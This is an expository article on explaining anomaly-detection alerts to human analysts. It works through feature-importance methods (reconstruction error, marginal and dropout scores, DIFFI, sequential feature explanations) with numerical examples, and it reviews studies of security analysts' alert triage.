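# Explaining anomaly alerts to human analysts with feature-importance scores

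## Anomaly alerts and the decision the analyst has to make

An anomaly detector is a program that learns what normal cases look like and scores how far a new case departs from them. Banks use them to monitor card payments, companies to monitor logins and network traffic, and manufacturers to monitor machine sensors. When a case scores high enough, it becomes an alert, and a human analyst has to decide whether to act on it, for example by blocking the card or stopping the machine, or to close it.

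Diop notes in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) that the dominant detectors give the analyst a score without indicating which features produced it, so any explanation has to come from a separate method afterwards. Feature-importance scores are a common form of explanation. They divide a case's anomaly score among the measurements that describe the case. To judge whether they help the analyst, we need to know what the detector computed and what counts as a good decision on an alert.

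### From measurements to an alert

A detector works on a feature vector, the list of measured values that describes one case. For one employee's day on a company network, the vector might hold the pages printed, the files copied and the hour of the last login. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) define an anomaly as a case $x$ for which $p^+(x)$, the probability density of normal cases, is at or below a small threshold $\tau$. In most applications the distribution of normal cases is unknown, so the detector estimates it from past data. These data are usually unlabelled and may already contain unnoticed anomalies, such as readings from a machine that had begun to wear out while engineers were recording it. The more anomalies the data contain, the more the learned boundary of normality expands to include them.

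An anomaly score is a single number that is higher for more unusual cases. One way to compute it is to take the negative logarithm of the estimated density. The score ranks cases, and those above a chosen threshold trigger alerts. Lowering the threshold catches more real anomalies but also sends the analyst more harmless cases. Ruff and colleagues point out that the right balance depends on the application. A fraud team may accept false alarms to avoid a miss, while a team that monitors a large live stream may not be able to. In practice, the threshold can be set by a fixed rule. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) sets it at the 95th percentile of the scores on normal training data, so about one normal case in twenty will trigger an alert if new data resemble the training data.

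Density models estimate the distribution of the data directly. In *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015), the detector fits a density to all the data, on the assumption that anomalies are too rare to distort it much, and ranks cases from lowest density to highest. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* (2025) includes a simple example, which fits a multivariate Gaussian and scores each case by its squared Mahalanobis distance, $(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. For a single feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. If employees print 20 pages a day on average with a standard deviation of 5, someone who prints 45 scores 25. With several features, the covariance matrix accounts for how they normally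 vary together, so a day of fairly heavy printing and very little time logged in can score high even if neither value is unusual by itself.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each case through a narrow middle layer and tries to rebuild it. After training on mostly normal data, it rebuilds normal cases well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt values. *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that the autoencoder was one of the strongest unsupervised baselines in the ADBench benchmark. However, the network sometimes rebuilds an anomaly quite accurately, which gives the anomaly a low score.

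An isolation forest does without an explicit model of normality. The algorithm takes a random subsample of the data, picks a feature and a cut-off value at random, splits the cases in two, and repeats until each case stands alone. A case far from the crowd tends to end up alone after few splits. Averaging over many such trees gives an expected path length $E[h(x)]$, and *Hybrid Autoencoder-Isolation Forest approach for time series anomaly detection* (2026), which concerns the operation of a particle accelerator, gives the score as

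$$s(x,n)=2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)}, \qquad c(n)=2H(n-1)-\frac{2(n-1)}{n},$$

where $c(n)$ is the typical path length in a tree built from $n$ cases and $H(m)$ is roughly $\ln m + 0.577$. For 256 cases $c(n)$ comes to about 10.2. A case that takes 10.2 splits on average therefore scores 0.5, and one that takes only 4 scores about 0.76.

Each of these methods measures unusualness differently, so the same working day can rank near the top for one detector and in the middle for another. An explanation of a score therefore applies only to the detector that produced it.

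### Unusual cases and cases that matter

None of the three calculations measures harm. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of a user whom a security detector flags for an unusually large amount of printing and copying. The volume is unusual, but the reason is harmless (the employee might be preparing binders for a training course). The case is a statistical outlier but not a meaningful anomaly, which for this security team would be someone stealing documents.

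Ruff and colleagues call every low-density case an anomaly, because the detection methods are the same whatever the cause. They also note a narrower usage, in which an anomaly comes from a different process and an outlier is a rare case from the same process. Among cats, for example, a dog is an anomaly and a cat of a rare breed is an outlier. An unsupervised score measures only rarity, so it cannot show which of the two an analyst is looking at.

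Part of the gap comes from missing context. A mean daily temperature below freezing would be anomalous in the Amazon rainforest but ordinary in Antarctica, and a detector that has the temperature but not the location cannot tell the two cases apart. The training course is the same kind of context, and it is more likely to be recorded in a calendar or remembered by a colleague than included in the feature vector.

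Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks, meet this problem daily. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners, who attributed most false positives to "benign triggers", alarms that fired correctly on behaviour with a legitimate explanation. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted them at a supercomputing centre in Illinois, where the network monitor produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these were related to successful attacks. At least 49% of the alerts from 2020 to 2022 were benign triggers, including scheduled scans by the centre's security staff and tests by outside firms working with it. Another 27% were failed attack attempts. The percentages do not apply to anomaly detectors, because these alerts came from predefined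 rules, but an unsupervised detector has no better access to the legitimate explanation than a rule has.

### Why most alerts are false

Even without benign triggers, most alerts can be false when real anomalies are rare. Suppose 10,000 events contain 10 real anomalies, and a detector flags 9 of them along with 1% of the normal events. About 100 of the 109 alerts would then be false.

| | Real anomalies | Normal events | Total |
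|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 90% of the anomalies and clears 99% of the normal events, but only 9 of its 109 alerts, about 8%, are real. Catching the one anomaly it misses would raise that share to just 9%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 15%. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, as above, about 500 normal events would enter the queue and the share would drop below 2%.

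*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the same arithmetic to a small computer installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion touching about ten records. Even if the system caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. The base-rate fallacy is people's habit of ignoring the frequency of real cases in the whole population when they interpret an alarm. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) concludes that the noise is structural and that better detection rules alone will not remove it.

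An analyst has to sort the 109 alerts, and analysts make mistakes too. If the analyst dismisses 3 of the 9 real anomalies, the system has missed 4 out of 10, although the detector missed only 1. Siddiqui and colleagues give this as the reason for explaining alerts. The miss rate that matters combines the detector's misses with the analyst's, and an analyst who faces too much information may overlook the values that make a case a real anomaly.

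### What an attribution explains

An attribution assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to this case's score. If an employee's day scored 30, an attribution might assign 24 to the pages printed, 5 to the files copied and 1 to the login hour. There are several ways to compute these numbers, and the best known is Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. All of them are meant to spare the analyst from searching the raw feature values for whatever was odd.

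*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one case, from global ones, which concern the model's behaviour across all its inputs. It uses local explanations because they help to find the cause of each anomaly. *Agentic AI for autonomous anomaly management in complex systems* (2025) makes the same distinction. An analyst investigating a single alert needs the local scores, because a feature such as login hour might drive most of a company's high anomaly scores over a year, and so top the global ranking, but contribute almost nothing to today's alert.

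An attribution explains only the score, though. For the employee with the binders, a correct attribution puts the page count first, and it would do the same for a thief who printed as much. The analyst knows to ask about the printing but still has to find out the reason for it. Siddiqui and colleagues expect a good ordering of features to help analysts recognise real anomalies sooner, but allow that it may not help them clear normal cases any faster. And if the detector flagged a real anomaly for an irrelevant reason, the features the analyst needs to recognise it may come late in the ordering.

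### Accepting the right alerts

When only 9 of 109 alerts are real, an analyst who dismisses them all is right 92% of the time but misses every real one. Accepting them all catches the nine but opens 100 pointless investigations. The better aim is calibrated acceptance, which means accepting alerts in proportion to how likely they are to be right and rejecting the wrong ones.

An explanation can make an analyst's decisions less accurate while appearing to help. Imagine an analyst who accepts 6 of 9 real alerts and 10 of 100 false ones. After she gets feature-importance scores, she accepts 8 of the real alerts and 40 of the false ones. She now misses fewer anomalies, but the share of her accepted alerts that are real has fallen from 6 in 16 to 8 in 48. The scores have mostly made her more willing to agree with the detector.

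Automation bias means following a system's output without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. In alert work, this includes confirming a false alert because the display looks authoritative and treating the absence of an alert as an all-clear. The second would have been a mistake at the centre that Yang and colleagues studied, where network alerts could not detect 4 of the 11 successful attacks. Users or other parties discovered those four.

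People can also ignore alerts that are real. Axelsson expected that a security officer would soon learn to ignore all alarms if only a small share were real, even when there were few enough to check. He did not measure this, but he pointed to security lore that the time to get past an ordinary alarm system is during the day, when the staff are used to false alarms. Yang and colleagues cite the data breach at the American retailer Target, where the security team did not heed the alerts it had received.

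An analyst can also reach the correct verdict without understanding the alert. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security centre six cases from the centre's own past alerts, which again came from rules. The analysts classified each case as a true or false alarm and explained why in their own words. They classified 60 of 72 correctly (83%), but their explanations identified the actual cause in only 22 of those 60. In one case, harmless traffic from software developers, 11 analysts gave the right verdict but only one could explain it.

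Moosmann and colleagues attribute the gap to intuition, but grant that some analysts may have had reasons they could not put into words. The study was small, took place at one centre and allowed about five minutes per case. Two of the six cases were real threats, a far higher share than in most live queues. Still, the study gives some reason not to treat a high rate of correct verdicts as evidence that analysts are checking alerts soundly, because analysts who rely on a sense that something looks normal may judge familiar alerts correctly and then get the first unfamiliar one wrong.

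### Alerts from detectors and alerts from classifiers

Many systems that send cases to analysts are trained classifiers, not anomaly detectors in the sense used so far. A classifier learns from past cases labelled, for example, "fraud" or "legitimate", and its risk score reflects how closely a new case resembles the labelled frauds. Ruff and colleagues regard learning from fully labelled and representative data as classification and not, strictly, anomaly detection. They reason that known anomalies rarely cover all the kinds that could turn up, because anything abnormal counts as an anomaly.

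An attribution means something different for a classifier than for an unsupervised detector. Suppose a company trains a classifier on past document thefts, and most of the thieves copied files to a memory stick and printed nothing. The classifier may give little weight to the number of pages printed, and a high contribution from copied files suggests that the activity resembles known thefts. An unsupervised detector would still raise the score for heavy printing, but the high contribution would mean only that few people print so much. The analyst would then have to decide whether the unusual activity is harmful, a question the classifier's training labels already partly answer.

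Labels help only partly, because they have problems too. Yang and colleagues warn that failed attacks and benign triggers fit neither "benign" nor "malicious", and that a model trained with them labeled malicious may produce even more irrelevant alerts. Labels sometimes come from analysts' verdicts on earlier alerts, so an analyst's mistakes can pass into the next model.

Most experiments on how people use explained alerts have involved trained classifiers, chiefly for fraud. If feature-importance scores help reviewers in these experiments, the benefit may come from the scores' link to known fraud, which an anomaly detector's scores lack. A null result is just as hard to apply to anomaly detectors, since reviewers may already have had most of what they needed from the classifier's risk score. Studies of rule-based alerts differ again, because the analyst can see from the rule which condition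 triggered the alert but must still work out why the condition arose.

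## Why the raw feature vector is not enough

An anomaly detector has no readable rule behind its alerts, so the simplest thing to show the analyst is the feature vector. For an account on a company network, it might be "28 logins, 500 MB downloaded". The analyst can't judge these numbers without knowing what the account usually does, and the vector leaves out other necessary information too.

### What a list of values omits

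Twenty-eight logins in a day would be routine for an account that a whole department shares but strange for one that its owner opens once a day. The detector learned the normal range from past data, but the raw feature vector shows the analyst only today's value.

The raw vector also usually lists values in the order of the database columns, so the one that raised the score could be anywhere in the list. This hardly matters with two features, but Siddiqui and colleagues warn that even tens of features can be hard to judge when they interact.

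Some values mean little to a person because engineers designed them for the detector. For example, 23:00 and 01:00 are far apart as plain numbers, so engineers often replace the hour with a sine and a cosine, which place the two times close together. A login at 23:00 then enters the vector as −0.26 and 0.97, and an analyst cannot tell from −0.26 that the login happened late in the evening. Even a plain name like "logins" needs a definition, because the count may include failed attempts, and the day may start at midnight in another time zone.

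The raw feature vector also doesn't show why the detector raised the alert, because different detectors can score the same vector differently.

Finally, a list of feature values shows each value separately, but many detectors also respond to how the values relate to each other.

### One account and three alerts

Suppose an account normally makes 20 logins a day, with a standard deviation of 4, and downloads 500 MB, with a standard deviation of 100. Both are normally distributed, and their correlation is 0.9, so a day with many logins is nearly always a day with large downloads. The detector flags three days:

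- Alert A: 20 logins and 900 MB
- Alert B: 26 logins and 350 MB
- Alert C: 28 logins and 500 MB

Subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation puts the two features on the same scale. This gives $x=(\text{logins}-20)/4$ and $y=(\text{MB}-500)/100$, so 28 logins become $x=2$, two standard deviations above average.

For the anomaly score, the example uses minus the natural logarithm of the density of these standardised values. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, define the score of a set of sensor readings in the same way, as the logarithm of one divided by the density. For two normally distributed features with correlation $\rho$, it is

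$$s(x,y)=\ln\left(2\pi\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\right)+\frac{x^2-2\rho xy+y^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}.$$

With $\rho=0.9$, this becomes

$$s(x,y)=1.0075+\frac{x^2-1.8xy+y^2}{0.38}.$$

For alert B, where $x=1.5$ and $y=-1.5$, the numerator is $2.25+4.05+2.25=8.55$. Dividing by 0.38 gives 22.5, and adding the constant gives 23.5.

| Alert | Logins | Downloads | In standard deviations | Fraction | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
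| A | 20 | 900 MB | (0, 4) | 16 / 0.38 = 42.1 | 43.1 |
| B | 26 | 350 MB | (1.5, −1.5) | 8.55 / 0.38 = 22.5 | 23.5 |
| C | 28 | 500 MB | (2, 0) | 4 / 0.38 = 10.5 | 11.5 |

On normal days, $x^2$ and $y^2$ each average 1 and $xy$ averages 0.9. The numerator therefore averages $1-1.62+1=0.38$, the fraction averages 1, and the score averages about 2.0. All three alerts score far above that. Only about one normal day in 37,000 would score as high as C, the lowest of the three.

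Standardised values are enough to show what is unusual about A. The number of logins is exactly average and the downloads are four standard deviations above average, so the analyst knows to ask about the downloads. But the two values do not show how much the score depends on there being only 20 logins. If the account had logged in 34 times that day, the same 900 MB would have scored only 9.0, because downloads are normally large on days with that many logins.

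B looks ordinary when each feature is viewed separately. Logins are at least 1.5 standard deviations from their average on about 13% of normal days, and so are downloads. A display that highlighted every value more than two standard deviations out would highlight nothing. B is unusual because the two values moved in opposite directions. An account that logs in 26 times usually downloads about 635 MB, and this one downloaded 350 MB. If the downloads had been 1.5 standard deviations above average, at 650 MB, the score would have been 2.2, close to an average day's score.

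In C, the standardised values suggest that the logins are abnormal, since the downloads are exactly average. But 28 logins usually come with about 680 MB of downloads, so the download figure could just as well be the wrong one. Someone who stole the password may have logged in eight extra times and taken nothing, or the owner may have had a busy day and the logging system failed to record 180 MB. Both explanations produce the same two numbers and the same score of 11.5, so the analyst needs other evidence, such as the network's own traffic records, to choose between them.

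With two features, a scatter plot would make the broken relation in B obvious. But fifty features make 1,225 pairs, and an unusual combination can involve three or more features, so plotting every combination soon becomes impractical.

### What analysts do when alarms lack context

Most of the field evidence comes from security operations centres and concerns alarms triggered by rules, so it bears on anomaly detectors only indirectly. Analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed in seven centres complained that commercial tools often described an alarm in one sentence and kept its logic secret. To find out what had set off the alarm, the analysts had to open the network packets, which was impossible when the traffic was encrypted. One of them said that without the packet contents "you're pretty blind".

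The analysts needed some information that packets did not contain. In one case, analysts spent time investigating heavy outgoing traffic from a customer to another company before discovering that the customer had recently bought that company. In another, a flood of unfamiliar network traffic at a centre turned out to come from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about. In the survey accompanying the interviews, 17 of 20 practitioners agreed that knowing the network's state was important for judging whether alerts were accurate.

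Newer papers describe much the same problem. *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (2026) says that alerts typically arrive as separate events, and analysts have to reconstruct what happened from system logs, network traces and audit records. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), one security practitioner complained that written reports "often just list IP addresses that communicated", so readers had to investigate again where the machines were and what they were for. Another said that without such information it was often impossible to tell clearly whether an alert was false.

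*A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) argues that some alerts are ambiguous in isolation, so tuning at the level of the single alert cannot resolve them. Analysts deal with these alerts by picking a property that seems important and looking for other records that share it. A minor alert that nobody would normally open may then turn out to be crucial. C is ambiguous in this way, at least until someone compares it with another record.

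The study by Moosmann and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that analysts simply need more data. Its 12 analysts had the same access as in their daily work, including the raw logs and a database listing each device's role and owner. Afterwards, many blamed their uncertainty on "missing information". Nearly everything they asked for was already in the logs or the database, but they had not managed to find it or make sense of it in time.

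The analysts did best when they could decide a case from one recognisable fact. The device database identified the scanner behind an alarm set off by a scheduled security scan, so all 12 correctly dismissed the alarm and eight could explain it. In a case with more than 31,000 logged events, nine gave the right verdict but only two explained it correctly. Many of the others mentioned the regular traffic but overlooked the domain name that mattered most. The strongest participants compared several log fields with the device database and looked for related patterns.

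Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is how the data are organised and presented, not how much there is. Their results fit this conclusion, but the six cases differed in other ways besides presentation, and most participants said they had too little time. No group in the study received feature-importance scores, so it cannot show whether such scores would have helped. Experiments that compare explained alerts with the data alone are a better test.

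In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) watched six US Navy analysts use Situ, a government anomaly detector that flags unusual network traffic whether or not it is malicious. The researchers staged an attack on a simulated network of about 1,000 addresses and gave the analysts 75 minutes to make sense of it while thinking aloud. Situ showed several views of the same data, each built on a different statistic, and the analysts had to combine them and decide which anomalies were worth investigating.

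Most of the analysts did not clearly understand how to use the anomaly scores. Some distrusted or misused the tool because they misunderstood how it produced the scores. Situ's documentation explained the scores, but some analysts found the explanations hard to follow. Oesch and colleagues recommend a pop-up beside each score, with links for those who want more detail. The study had six participants and no second version of the tool for comparison, so it cannot show that the pop-ups would solve the problem. It does suggest that analysts need more than the data and a score to work out how the two are connected.

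### What the raw record is good for

The raw feature vector is still useful because it contains exactly the values the detector used, unfiltered. An explanation that shows only the top few features hides the rest, and if the explanation method picked the wrong ones, the analyst needs the full list to notice.

Analysts can also use the log entries behind the vector to check whether the detector received bad data. Suppose the account downloaded 500 MB on the day of alert A, but the logging system counted one 400 MB transfer twice. The detector would receive 900 MB and score it correctly, and a faithful attribution would rank downloads first. The alert would be false even though everything in it was consistent, and an analyst would have to open the list of transfers to find the duplicate.

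An analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues gave an example of how an alarm can mislead without the record. Some security tools look for the words "drop table", a database command that attackers use to delete data. One customer sells a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale sets off the alarm. The alarm's name suggests an attack, but an analyst could see from the text of the message that it is a furniture order.

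Analysts should therefore be able to open the full vector and the log entries behind it from the alert, with units and definitions for each feature. But this raw data is a poor explanation because it gives the analyst nothing in particular to check. An analyst who saw only "28 logins, 500 MB" for alert C would have little reason to open the transfer log. If the display also showed that downloads were about 180 MB lower than usual for a day with 28 logins, she could look there for a gap.

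## Scores read from the detector and the order in which to show features

The attributions that need the least computation use numbers the detector already has or can easily compute. An autoencoder compares each value with its reconstruction, a density model can calculate how improbable each value is, and an isolation forest records which features it used to split the data. Each method gives a score per feature, but the scores measure different things. For the account that averages 20 logins and 500 MB a day, they can disagree about which feature was responsible for an alert.

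### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder's anomaly score is an average of squared errors over the features, so the feature with the largest error contributes most to the score. But Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, warn that a normal feature can also have a large error if it usually moves together with one that has become abnormal.

This happens in alert A, which has 20 logins and 900 MB of downloads. Suppose the company uses a simple relative of the autoencoder that keeps only the first principal component, the direction in which normal days vary most. Logins and downloads rise and fall together, so this direction is the line on which both are the same number of standard deviations from average. The detector rebuilds each day as the nearest point on that line by replacing both standardized values with their mean.

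In standard deviations, A is (0, 4), so the detector rebuilds it as (2, 2), or 28 logins and 700 MB. The error is $(4-2)^2=4$ on downloads and $(0-2)^2=4$ on logins, so logins account for half the total error even though they were exactly average. With this detector, the two errors are equal on every day, because the mean of two values is equally far from both. The errors are 2.25 each for B and 1 each for C.

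The even split describes the detector fairly, since the detector's score depends only on the gap between the two values. But it doesn't help an analyst decide which figure to check. Adding "expected 28 logins" to the display could even lead her to look for eight missing logins.

The problem shrinks when more features share the pattern. If ten features rose and fell together equally and only one was off, by 4 standard deviations, the detector would rebuild all ten as 0.4. That feature would have an error of 13.0 and the other nine 0.16 each, so it would stand out.

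### The improbability of each value alone

With a density model, the analyst can instead see a marginal score for each feature, which measures how improbable its value is given no other information about the day. For a standardised, normally distributed feature, the score is the negative natural logarithm of the density, $0.92+z^2/2$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean. It averages 1.4 on normal days.

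In A, logins score 0.9 and downloads 8.9, so the marginal scores single out downloads, unlike the reconstruction errors. In B, both features score 2.0, barely more than on a normal day, although B's anomaly score of 23.5 is twice that of C. An analyst who saw only the two feature scores would not understand why the detector had raised an alert.

B's two marginal scores add up to 4.1, out of an anomaly score of 23.5. The other 19.4 comes from the broken relation between logins and downloads and belongs to neither feature alone. Shapley values are one rule for dividing it between them. Takeishi and Kawahara accept that marginal scores work well when anomalies affect each feature independently, but they think this assumption may be too restrictive in practice.

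### Removing one feature at a time

Dropout scores measure how far the anomaly score falls when a feature is removed from the detector. In a density model, removing a feature means using the density of the remaining ones. Without downloads, A's score falls from 43.1 to 0.9, so downloads get a dropout score of 42.2. Without logins, it falls to 8.9, so logins get 34.2. Logins score highly here too because 900 MB of downloads is much more unusual on a day with 20 logins than when nothing else is known about the day.

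| Case | Feature | Reconstruction error | Marginal score | Dropout score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Logins | 4 | 0.9 | 34.2 |
| A | Downloads | 4 | 8.9 | 42.2 |
| B | Logins | 2.25 | 2.0 | 21.5 |
| B | Downloads | 2.25 | 2.0 | 21.5 |
| C | Logins | 1 | 2.9 | 10.6 |
| C | Downloads | 1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| Average of normal days | Either | 0.05 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Dropout shows that both features matter in B, which the marginal scores did not show. It has the opposite weakness when two features carry the same information. On a day with 34 logins and 900 MB of downloads, the anomaly score is 9.0. It falls to 8.9 without logins and to 7.0 without downloads, so the dropout scores are only 0.1 and 2.0. Both values are at least 3.5 standard deviations above average, but when one is removed, the detector can still use the other.

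### Depth in an isolation forest

An isolation forest has no density to consult. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2020), in *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI*, read feature importance from the trees. Their method for a single case, Local-DIFFI, follows the case down each tree to the point where it stands alone. If that takes $h_t$ splits in tree $t$, every split on the way earns

$$\frac{1}{h_t}-\frac{1}{h_{\max}}$$

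for the feature it used, where $h_{\max}$ is the maximum depth of a tree. The method adds up each feature's earnings over all trees and divides by the number of splits that used the feature. The division is necessary because the forest picks its features at random, and one that came up more often would otherwise get a higher total by luck. The second fraction makes sure that a tree which reaches its maximum depth without isolating the case adds nothing.

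Suppose a forest's trees can be up to 8 splits deep, and one tree isolates alert A after two splits, both on downloads. Each split scores $1/2-1/8=0.375$. Another tree needs four splits, one on downloads and three on logins, and each scores $1/4-1/8=0.125$. A feature's importance is its average score per split. Downloads total 0.875 over three splits, for an importance of about 0.29, and logins total 0.375 over three splits, for an importance of 0.125.

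All splits on one path get the same credit, including those that did nothing to separate the case, so the useful features stand out only after averaging over many trees. Carletti and colleagues also have a global version, which covers the whole model. It gives more weight to splits that divide the data unevenly, and the most to a split that cuts off a single case. Local-DIFFI can't weight splits this way because it has only one case.

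In B, the two features should get about equal importance, because they are equally far from average and the forest treats them alike. The analyst would see a tie, with no sign that the combination was the problem.

Carletti and colleagues tested Local-DIFFI on artificial data with two relevant features and four of noise. They generated 300 anomalies that were extreme in the first feature, the second or both. For every anomaly the forest detected, Local-DIFFI ranked the extreme feature or features first. SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values, did the same but took 0.22 seconds per case, compared with 0.02 for Local-DIFFI.

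The second test used 213 glass samples described by nine measurements, with window glass as the normal class. The researchers expected aluminium and barium to distinguish headlamp glass, because manufacturers use aluminium as a reflective coating and barium for heat resistance. The forest flagged 28 of the 29 headlamp samples, and Local-DIFFI ranked barium and aluminium highest in the vast majority of them. SHAP also put barium first but nearly always put magnesium second. Carletti and colleagues count this in favour of their method. However, their expectation came from knowledge about glass, not about the forest, and magnesium may have raised the forest's scores. If it did, SHAP described the detector more accurately, even though Local-DIFFI came closer to what a glass expert would look for.

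They also hope that importance scores which agree with human knowledge will make users "more prone to lessen the supervision", at least where little is at stake. This would be risky for alerts, because a high score for pages printed would match what an analyst expects of a document thief even if the employee was only preparing binders.

### Revealing features in order

Siddiqui, Fern and their co-authors focused more on the order of the features than on the sizes of their scores. Their sequential feature explanations first show the analyst only the most important feature. If she cannot decide, she sees the second as well, and so on until she can. For A, the display would start with "900 MB downloaded" and add "20 logins" only if she needed it. The aim is to let her recognise a real anomaly from as few features as possible.

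To choose the order, Siddiqui and colleagues imagine an analyst who compares two probabilities: how likely the revealed values are on a normal day, and how likely they are if the case is an anomaly. Nobody knows in advance what an anomaly will look like, so they assume that all values are equally likely in that case. The comparison then depends only on the normal density, and the analyst becomes suspicious fastest if each new feature pushes that density as low as possible. Their main method, SeqMarg (sequential marginal), therefore chooses the $i$-th feature by the rule

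$$e_i=\arg\min_{j\notin E_{i-1}} f\left(x_{E_{i-1}},\,x_j\right),$$

where $E_{i-1}$ is the set of features already revealed and $f$ is the density of the revealed values together with the candidate $x_j$. In words, it adds whichever feature makes the revealed part of the case least probable. They compare it with three variants:

| | Each feature by itself (independent) | Taking earlier choices into account (sequential) |
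|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Sort features by how improbable each value is | Add the feature that makes the revealed set least probable |
| Dropout | Sort features by how normal the case looks without each | Remove the feature whose absence makes the rest look most normal, then repeat on the rest |

The marginal rule compares densities of different features, so its ranking depends on their units. In alert C, logins are two standard deviations above average and downloads are exactly average, and on the standardised scale logins come first. Measured per login and per megabyte, the densities are 0.0135 for logins and 0.0040 for downloads, and downloads would come first only because a megabyte is a small unit. An engineer who applies the rule to raw values may get an order that reflects the units more than the anomaly.

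SeqMarg is greedy, meaning it takes the best next step and never goes back. In the 2019 journal version of the paper, Siddiqui and colleagues prove that finding the best possible order is NP-hard, so no known method can find it quickly in every case. They also show that the greedy order can be arbitrarily bad when two values are common individually but very rare together, as in alert B.

Suppose B's record also included pages printed, which is unrelated to the other two features and was 1.8 standard deviations above average that day. SeqMarg would show pages first, because 1.8 is further from average than 1.5. It would then show logins or downloads, so the analyst couldn't see the broken relation between them until the third feature appeared. Independent dropout would do better. Removing either logins or downloads lowers the score by 21.5, while removing pages lowers it by 2.5, so the two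 features that matter would come first. Sequential dropout might show logins first, but downloads look ordinary once logins are removed, so it would show pages second.

### A test with simulated analysts

Siddiqui and colleagues measure an explanation by its minimum feature prefix, the smallest number of features that an analyst must see, in the given order, to recognise a real anomaly. Counting this with human experts would have been impractical on the scale they wanted, so they simulated the analyst. The simulated analyst is a set of random forests, which are classifiers made of many decision trees. The researchers trained one forest for every possible subset of features, using the true labels. After each new feature, the forest for that subset estimates the probability that the case is normal, and the analyst "recognises" the anomaly once this falls to a threshold $\tau$:

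$$\text{MFP}=\min\{i : P(\text{normal}\mid x_{E_i})\le\tau\}.$$

They averaged the number of features the analyst needed over thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If the probability were 0.6 after one feature, 0.25 after two and 0.08 after three, the analyst would need three features at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 and two at 0.3, for an average of about 2.7.

The test cases came from seven public data sets with between 3 and 11 features, on subjects such as wine, concrete and abalone. The researchers treated some classes as anomalies and the rest as normal, and sampled the two in varying proportions to make over 10,000 benchmarks. The detector combined 45 density models, each a mixture of Gaussians. The researchers explained only real anomalies that the detector had ranked in the top 10%, because an analyst would rarely see the others. For comparison, they tried showing features in random order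 and using an "oracle" that looked up the best features for the simulated analyst at each step.

All four methods beat random orders, often by a wide margin. The marginal methods were never significantly worse than dropout and were significantly better on four of the seven data sets. On the space shuttle data set, the marginal methods came close to the oracle, while dropout was closer to random. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that dropout gives too weak a signal at the start, because the scores for removing different single features are often nearly the same. This would happen when the remaining features keep the anomaly score high after any one feature is removed, as on the day with 34 logins.

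Taking earlier choices into account hardly helped. SeqMarg was slightly but significantly better than the independent version on only one of the seven data sets. On most of the data sets, the oracle needed only about one feature, which suggests that few of the anomalies depended on combinations. When the researchers replaced the detector with an ideal one that used the simulated analyst's own probabilities, SeqMarg often beat the independent version and matched the oracle on all but one data set. Combinations can therefore matter, but an ordering method can use them only if the detector has learned the right ones.

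They also used the KDD-Cup data, a standard benchmark for network intrusion detection, with about 620,000 web connections, 4,000 attacks and 41 features. Both marginal methods needed an average of about one of the 41 features, and dropout did much worse. Most of these attacks could therefore be recognized from a single value, so the result has little bearing on alerts like B.

The journal version adds two larger data sets, with 36 and about 50 features, on which SeqMarg did beat the independent version with an ordinary detector. It also tests a slower search, which examines many possible orders and discards those that cannot beat the best one found. This search was better at making cases improbable under the detector, but it never beat the best greedy method at convincing the simulated analyst, and on two data sets it did clearly worse. This is probably because the detector's scores differed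 from the simulated analyst's judgments of what was suspicious, and the more thorough search fit the detector's scores more closely.

In the dissertation *Why is this an Anomaly?*, Mokoena (2019) objects that the minimum prefix ignores most of how the analyst's certainty changes along the way. Two orders can reach the threshold after the same number of features even if one made the analyst nearly certain much earlier. Mokoena therefore measures the area under the whole certainty curve. In one example, two orders need the same number of features (seven or eight, depending on the threshold), but their areas are 0.67 and 0.46.

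On this measure, Mokoena, Celik and Marivate (2022) report in *Why is this an anomaly?* that their best feature orders outperform the best sequential feature explanations. Their best method overall draws samples and ranks the features by eliminating them one after another from a classifier. Siddiqui and colleagues had objected to earlier methods that trained a separate model, because such a model may show what sets a case apart without explaining why the detector flagged it. That objection could also apply to the classifier used here.

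### False alerts and human analysts

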